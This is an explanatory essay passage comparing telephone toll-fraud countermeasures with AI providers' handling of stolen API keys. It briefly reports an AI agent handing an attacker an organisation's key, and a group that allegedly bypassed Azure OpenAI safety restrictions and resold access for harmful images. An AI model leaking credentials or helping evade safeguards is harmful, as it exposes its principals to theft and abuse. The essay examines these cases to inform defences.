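A liability rule gives one company a reason to prevent fraud, but the telephone network had weaknesses that no single company could fix. A carrier could not redesign its customers' switches, cancel a card that another company had issued, or trace a call back past the carrier that had handed it over. Carriers and regulators worked on these problems together, with mixed results.

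### Making switches report an answered call

Carriers normally charge for a call from the moment they receive a signal that someone has answered. When an outsider dialled an employee's extension directly, that signal had to come from the employer's PBX, and some PBXs never sent it. The carrier then recorded an unanswered call and charged nothing, however long the two people talked. The FCC said in its 1993 proposal that carriers had been losing tens of millions of dollars this way.

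The PBX's owner lost nothing, so it had no reason to replace the equipment, and carriers could not choose their customers' equipment. The FCC had more influence because manufacturers had to register equipment before customers could connect it to the public network. In 1990 the FCC made the signal a condition of registration. The FCC's *Billing protection* requires a PBX to send the signal when an extension or an attendant answers, when the caller hears a prompt to dial more digits, and when the PBX connects the caller back out to the public network. A busy line or an unanswered extension does not count as an answered call. The owner must not be able to switch the signal off easily through software.

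The rule applied to equipment manufactured from the end of 1991, and to older equipment installed or moved after the middle of 1992, so an older PBX that stayed in place was exempt. The FCC published no later estimate of the losses, so the size of the effect is unknown. The rule also did not address dishonest carriers that fake an answer signal to charge for a call they never connected, as happened to the caller who dialled Cuba and reached an audiobook.

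### Checking cards and lines

A customer could use a local telephone company's calling card for calls that a long-distance company carried. The long-distance company had no record of the card, so each local company kept a database that other companies could query before connecting a call. The same database showed whether a line accepted collect calls.

A sudden jump in queries about one card could lead the local company to cancel it. Local companies told the FCC that they had no other way to detect fraud through the database. A thief could evade detection by working out the threshold and staying just below it, or by making a single call that lasted all night, since each call produced only one query.

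Carriers found it easier to share whether a card was valid than to share the call records that would have identified a thief. The local companies wanted each query to the card database to include the calling number and the number called, to learn a customer's habits and notice calls to places associated with fraud. Long-distance companies had this information but did not routinely supply it. The FCC asked whether they should have to, and whether they could charge for it. The companies also had to settle who would pay if the database wrongly approved a card, because the cardholder owed at most $50 and the local companies' tariffs limited their own liability.

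### Tracing and signing calls

Tracing a call was also difficult because each carrier knew only which company had handed it the call. By 1993 carriers had agreed to trace calls for one another while the caller was still on the line. The FCC listed this as progress but did not report how many callers the carriers found.

The TRACED Act, which the US Congress passed in 2019 to reduce illegal automated calls, made this cooperation compulsory. The FCC had to designate one industry group to coordinate tracing. The group can work after a call has ended by asking each carrier in turn where the call came from. The act also required carriers to adopt a system called STIR/SHAKEN, which lets them check whether a caller is using a false number:

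1. The caller's carrier rates the call. An A means that it knows the customer and knows that the customer may use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C that it knows neither, which is common for calls from abroad.
2. The carrier adds a digital signature to the call.
3. The receiving carrier fetches the first carrier's certificate from a public store and uses it to check the signature.
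4. The receiving carrier decides whether to connect the call, label it as suspicious or block it.

The system works only if most carriers take part. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers*, a summary of a report by the fraud-detection company TNS, says that carriers signed 85 percent of calls between the largest networks in 2025 but only 17.5 percent of calls between smaller ones. It attributes the gap to small carriers being slower to modernize their networks. A scammer can therefore look for a small carrier that doesn't sign calls.

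A call with a valid signature can still be fraudulent. GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* describes how scammers use SIM boxes, devices that hold many mobile SIM cards, to place calls from inside a carrier's own network. The carrier vouches for these calls because they appear to come from its own subscribers. Scammers can also rent real numbers, which is why a group of state attorneys general has been asking the FCC since 2021 to make numbers harder to get. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that on November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecommunications companies from direct access to American numbers, a measure also meant to hinder espionage.

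The number of automated calls, or robocalls, has hardly changed since the largest carriers had to start signing calls in mid-2021. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* puts it at 50 to 55 billion a year for five years, with 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025. The estimates come from YouMail, which sells call blocking. The latest figures show a lower annual total but a rising monthly one:

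- Americans received 48.7 billion robocalls in the 12 months to July 2026, about 7 percent fewer than in calendar year 2025.
- The monthly figure was just over 4.25 billion in June, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026).
- It reached 4.35 billion in July, the highest in a year and over 15 percent above the low of October 2025, as ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports.

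These totals are a poor measure of fraud because they include lawful calls such as payment reminders. Telemarketing and suspected scams made up 49 percent of the July calls. Other evidence is also discouraging. KSL's *Utah spam call complaints surge after years of declines* reports that complaints about unwanted calls rose roughly 26 percent nationally in 2025. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Formella pushes federal government to further crackdown on illegal robocalls* (2026) puts Americans' losses to scam calls and texts in 2025 at nearly $2 billion.

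Nobody knows how many calls there would have been without the act. Automated calling has become cheaper since it passed, so the act could have prevented some calls even if the total stayed flat. TNS (2026) credits STIR/SHAKEN with meaningful progress among the leading carriers but says it cannot stop the fraud alone. TNS sells the additional protection it recommends, though the robocall totals support its conclusion.

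### Refusing to pay for fraudulent calls

In international revenue share fraud, carriers pay one another after the calls have ended, which leaves time to stop the payments. The hijacked PBX in the weekend example left the victim's carrier owing the next carrier $50,400. If the victim's carrier refuses to pay, the next carrier loses money unless it also refuses to pay the one after it, and so on down to the business that supplied the number. The fraudster still gets paid if the carriers closest to that business keep paying.

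The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 gives regulators some power to break this chain. A national authority can order companies to block a number in cases of fraud or misuse and to withhold the related payments. The order binds companies in that country, but the calls usually cross several countries. Alksnis (2026), speaking for the international carrier Proximus Global at a workshop of European regulators, said that national measures work but stop at the border, and that two-thirds of fraud losses involve international traffic.

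The Global Leaders' Forum, an association of some of the largest international carriers, has a voluntary code of conduct. Signatories promise to block number ranges they have identified as fraudulent, take reasonable steps to keep money from the fraudsters and share information with one another. By September 2025, 26 carriers had signed. To pass the forum's assessment, a carrier must score over 85 percent on each of seven principles and supply evidence, and 21 passed in 2025.

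The forum also surveys carriers about fraud. About 30 answered the latest survey, in the Global Leaders' Forum's *2025 GLF Fraud Report* (2025).

| Share of carriers that reported | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less voice fraud than a year earlier | 50% | 52% |
| A high volume of international revenue share fraud | 48% | 67% |
| A high financial impact from it | 50% | 58% |
| Recovering more than 40 percent of the money they disputed | 58% | 48% |
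| Recovering less than 10 percent | 12% | 21% |

The forum presents the 52 percent as the best result it has recorded, and credits better detection and cooperation. But the survey covered only about 30 carriers, so one carrier's answer shifts the result by about three percentage points, which is more than the improvement on 2024. 29 percent of carriers said voice fraud had increased. The carriers judged their own performance, and the survey weighted small and large carriers equally.

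A carrier can also report less fraud because fraudsters have moved elsewhere. One respondent believed that fraud was increasing but that better management kept more of it off the carrier's network. This helps that carrier's customers, but it may only move the fraudulent calls to a carrier with weaker controls.

The recovery figures are easier to interpret because they concern money. The forum measures a dispute's success by the share of the disputed amount that the other carrier credits. In the weekend example, a carrier that recovered 40 percent would get back $20,160 of the $50,400, and one that recovered less than 10 percent would get back under $5,040. It is unclear from the survey whether recovery is getting harder. Fewer carriers recovered over 40 percent of the disputed amount than in 2024, yet 40 percent of respondents said their success rate had improved and only 17 percent said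 it had declined. A change in respondents between years could explain the contradiction.

Paperwork is part of the difficulty, because carriers often require a police report before they accept a dispute. A carrier that detected the fraud within an hour may have to wait for its customer to persuade the police to write one. In the survey, 59 percent of respondents would accept other evidence, such as proof from the network where the calls should have ended. Respondents also complained that other carriers received their alerts but were slow to block the numbers.

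Withholding payment may have worked better against SMS pumping. The share of carriers reporting a high financial impact from pumping fell from 62 to 50 percent in a year. The forum attributes the drop to faster detection and to carriers refusing to pay, but the sample is so small that the drop represents only a few carriers.

Lists of abused numbers help until the fraudsters change numbers, which the busiest suppliers do about every five days. Blocking whole countries works for longer, and one carrier said it had reduced fraud by no longer carrying calls to premium services in the Pacific. But the five countries where carriers reported the most revenue share fraud included the United States and Spain, alongside Tunisia, Burundi and Madagascar, and no international carrier can stop calls to the United States. Other respondents found fraud mainly in number ranges officially assigned to ordinary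 mobile phones, so blocking a range also cuts off honest subscribers.

The code's main penalty is lost business, and that penalty may be weakening. In 2024, 68 percent of carriers said a peer's compliance affected their willingness to trade with it, but in 2025 only 48 percent did. One respondent warned that without consequences the assessment "risks becoming a box-ticking exercise".

### Why prosecution did little

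Criminal cases could have deterred fraudsters who treated a blocked line as a cost of doing business. The FBI and the Secret Service investigated telephone fraud jointly, and the carriers' association CFCA still has police members who receive its alerts. But witnesses at the FCC's 1992 hearing said that prosecutions were rare, and the FCC recorded several reasons:

- **Money.** Federal prosecutors took only cases with large losses, because toll fraud cases needed a lot of staff time.
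- **Expertise.** Many investigators and prosecutors had no training in telephone fraud.
- **Sentences.** Convictions often led to a suspended sentence or a short time in prison, which made the work look even less worthwhile.
- **Law.** Most federal investigations relied on a statute that Congress had written for credit card fraud. Prosecutors had to show that someone had accessed a person's account, but a fraudster who invented a new identity for a cellular phone after every call had accessed nobody's. The Secret Service estimated that as few as thirteen states had laws specifically against telephone fraud.

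Prosecutors' loss threshold protected fraudsters who stole a little from each of many victims. With a hypothetical threshold of $100,000, thefts of $20,000 from each of ten companies would qualify only if somebody connected them. A carrier could connect them from its call records, but each victim saw only its own bill.

Large cases sometimes ended in prison, as when Aziz's money launderer was jailed. But removing one group has limited effect while the fraud is still profitable. Alksnis told the European regulators that police had dismantled 12 scam call centres in 2024 and that the traffic rebounded within two months. Those centres deceived people over the telephone rather than stealing calls, so they are only a rough guide to toll fraud.

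### Cancelling keys and suing resellers

AI companies have adopted some of these measures, mostly without a regulator. The code-sharing site GitHub runs the closest counterpart to the shared card database. It searches public code for strings that look like access keys and reports them to the companies that issued them. Anthropic automatically cancels any Claude key that GitHub reports.

Thieves can find a published key within minutes, but a search that runs as soon as someone publishes the code can find it first. Cancelling a key is also simpler and less disruptive than blocking a range of telephone numbers, because one company issued the key and no unrelated user shares it.

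The search finds only keys that people publish in the places it scans. It would not have found METR's key, which an AI agent gave the attacker in a private session, or the logins that people typed into a fake application page. It would also have had difficulty with Google's old Maps keys, because keys that could reach Gemini looked the same as keys that could not.

Microsoft has also gone to court, accusing a group of using stolen customer keys to get into its Azure OpenAI service. A federal court in Virginia unsealed the civil complaint in January 2025. Microsoft said the group collected exposed credentials from public websites, bypassed the service's safety restrictions and resold access to people who used it to make harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The court let Microsoft seize a website that was central to the operation.

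In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said the seizure had led members of the group to blame one another, and it was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators in the United States and abroad. These are Microsoft's own statements, and it published no measure of how much stolen use stopped. Other sellers were still in business in November 2026, when Google described its suspicions about Jet Night.

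The lawsuit nonetheless avoided some obstacles that the FCC's witnesses described. Microsoft could combine thefts from several customers in one case, and it had the staff and technical records to pursue it, which a developer with a $6,700 bill lacks. A stolen key also fits a law about access to someone's account better than an invented telephone identity did. But a civil court in Virginia cannot easily collect money from a defendant in Iran, and the operators of a seized website can replace it as easily as a telephone number unless the seizure reveals who they are.

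Warnings about AI abuse are shared less systematically than carriers' fraud alerts. METR learned of the second wave of attackers from a tip-off, and Truffle Security published its finding about Google's keys for anyone who happened to read it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information, but the agreement mainly concerns risks to public safety and national security rather than stolen customer accounts.

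### Which institutions AI has and lacks

Telephone companies needed to act together largely because a call passed through several of them, and a carrier that wanted to stop payments had to persuade companies in other countries. A request to a commercial AI model usually ends at one provider, which issued the key, checks it, runs the model and sends the bill. That provider can cancel a key worldwide in seconds without asking anyone.

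| Telephone measure | What it relied on | Position in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal for answered calls | Compulsory registration of equipment | Nobody registers model-server software |
| Card database | Issuers that answered one another's queries | Each provider checks its own keys, but there is no common list of abusive customers |
| Call tracing | Records at every carrier, and a duty to supply them | The provider's records end at the reseller's server |
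| Withheld payments | Carriers that settled up after the calls | The thief receives no share of the token price |
| Signed calls | A common standard that a regulator enforced | A key identifies the account that pays, whoever is using it |

AI companies have no payments to withhold, but this matters little because a thief earns no commission on tokens. Tracing is a larger problem, because the provider sees the internet address of the reseller's server and only the reseller knows who sent the request. A telephone carrier had to answer when the designated group asked where a call had come from. But a criminal reseller has no licence to lose, so a provider needs a court order or a seizure like Microsoft's to see its records.

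Providers could share a list of abusive customers without a regulator. They could tell one another which payment cards or devices they had linked to stolen keys, much as AT&T compared new accounts with those it had closed for fraud. They would have to protect customers' privacy. They would also need a way to remove innocent customers from the list, because a mistake would shut a customer out of every large provider at once. Telephone companies' mistakes did less harm, since a wrongly cancelled calling card could be replaced and its owner could still pay with coins.

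Oversight of telephony today is also more divided than "one regulator per country" suggests. Alksnis complains that telecommunications, data protection, financial and consumer authorities and the police each see only part of the problem, and that carriers are unsure of their legal position when they act in good faith against fraud. An AI provider that pauses a suspicious account faces some of the same uncertainty, and has no sector regulator to ask.

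Open models are the hardest case because anyone can download one and run it. When strangers use an unprotected Ollama server, there is no provider to notice the traffic and no key to cancel. A counterpart to the FCC's 1990 rule would make such software require a password for connections from other computers, and make that protection hard to switch off by accident. The FCC could impose its rule because manufacturers needed its approval to sell a PBX. The makers of model-server software need nobody's approval, and users can change the code, so the makers would have to adopt the safer setting voluntarily. Like the PBXs that nobody moved, servers already running would still stay open until their owners updated them.
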